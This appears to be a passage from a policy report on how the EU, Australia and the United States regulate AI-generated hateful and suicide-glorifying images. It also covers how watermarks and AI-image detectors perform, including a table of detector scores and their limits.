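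**European Union.** The Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and act on those reports. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including those to minors and mental health. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. EU countries must criminalize public incitement to hatred, including through pictures, but there is no equivalent EU-wide crime of glorifying suicide.

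German law bans Nazi symbols but makes exceptions for teaching, research, art and reporting, much as OpenAI now does.

These duties fit a social network better than a private conversation with an image generator, where only the user sees the picture. Lawmakers designed them for content that one person stores or publishes through a service. OpenAI describes checking shared ChatGPT conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish in its report for 2024 under the Act.

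The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates image generators themselves, mainly through transparency rules. Providers must mark generated pictures in a form that software can read. The law set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers a few more months for generators already on the market. Professional users must also disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. That definition excludes an obvious cartoon of a religious minority as vermin. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to people who make pictures for non-professional purposes.

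**Australia.** Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require many online services, including AI companion chatbots, to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A separate standard covers the worst material, such as content that promotes terrorism. It applies to some generators and to websites that distribute AI models, so Australia regulates hosts of open models more directly than most countries do. The codes and the standard largely exclude ordinary hateful caricatures. Displaying Nazi symbols in public has been a federal crime since January 2024, with exceptions for religious, educational and artistic purposes. CyberWell notes that Australia's 2025 National AI Plan adds few binding rules and relies mostly on existing law.

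In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful pictures from government punishment. The main exceptions, incitement and threats, are narrow. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish incitement only if someone intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Threats can be crimes if they target particular people. A picture that shows a minority as rats usually fits neither exception.

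Glorifying suicide gets similar protection. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. A picture that praises suicide in general is much closer to encouragement than to assistance.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is unclear how far it protects a company from liability for a picture its own model generated, because the law covers only material that comes from someone else. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide may help settle this.

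The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so Midjourney can legally refuse every request for a swastika while SpaceXSI refuses very few. Company rules therefore matter more in the United States than in Europe, and a change in one company's policy can have the effect of a new law.

The best-known enforcement cases over AI-generated images concern sexual images. Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X in January 2026 over images that Grok had made. These cases show that regulators can act when a generator is built into a social network. They are less useful for judging how regulators could act on images that promote hate or glorify suicide, because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere and far easier to define. A regulator that wanted to punish a company for a peaceful picture of a death would first have to show that the picture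 promotes suicide, and then that the company had a duty to stop it.

### What provenance marks and detectors can do

OpenAI marks its pictures with both C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark. Using both helps because websites often discard metadata when they process an upload, while a watermark can survive. A valid mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's generator, but a missing mark proves little because the picture may have come from an open-weight model or lost its metadata.

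A clear AI label does not make a caricature of a Jewish banker less hateful, because nobody had mistaken it for a photograph. CyberWell points out that posts can follow a platform's disclosure rules and still spread antisemitism. A label helps more when the harm comes from a false claim, as with the generated picture used to accuse a Bondi Beach victim of faking his wounds.

Labeling an image as AI-generated does little to reduce the harm when the image glorifies suicide, because it still presents death as beautiful and the person who requested it already knows that AI made it.

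Marks can also help platforms find copies of videos they have already removed, a use that CyberWell recommends. SpaceXSI is permissive, but it forbids users to remove watermarks or metadata.

If a picture has no mark, a platform can use a detector, a classifier that estimates whether AI made it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* tested seven detectors on its 1,500 pictures. An average score of 100% would mean complete certainty that AI made every picture. Four detectors gave lower average scores to more extreme content. Three detectors whose training also included generated pictures collected from social media gave higher average scores.

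| Detector | Safe pictures | Extreme pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| DeFake | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| RINE | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| NPR | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| SPAI with social media pictures | 81.4% | 97.3% |
| RINE with social media pictures | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| NPR with social media pictures | 60.0% | 73.1% |

The scores were probably lower because the original detectors had learned mostly from pictures of everyday scenes. Developers can apparently fix this with more varied training data. The study combined all kinds of harm, including sexual and violent pictures, so it doesn't show how much scores change for hate or self-harm in particular.

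The share of extreme pictures that SPAI caught may differ from its average score of 79.9%. Suppose a platform flags every picture that scores above 50%. If all the extreme pictures scored 80%, the platform would catch them all. If four-fifths scored 100% and the rest scored zero, the average would still be 80%, but the platform would miss one in five.

A more serious limitation is that every picture in the test came from AI, so the test could not measure false alarms. A detector trained on social media pictures might have become better at recognising generated images, or it might partly have learned to treat shocking content as a sign of AI. In the second case, it would do very well on this test but would label a genuine photograph of an atrocity as fake.
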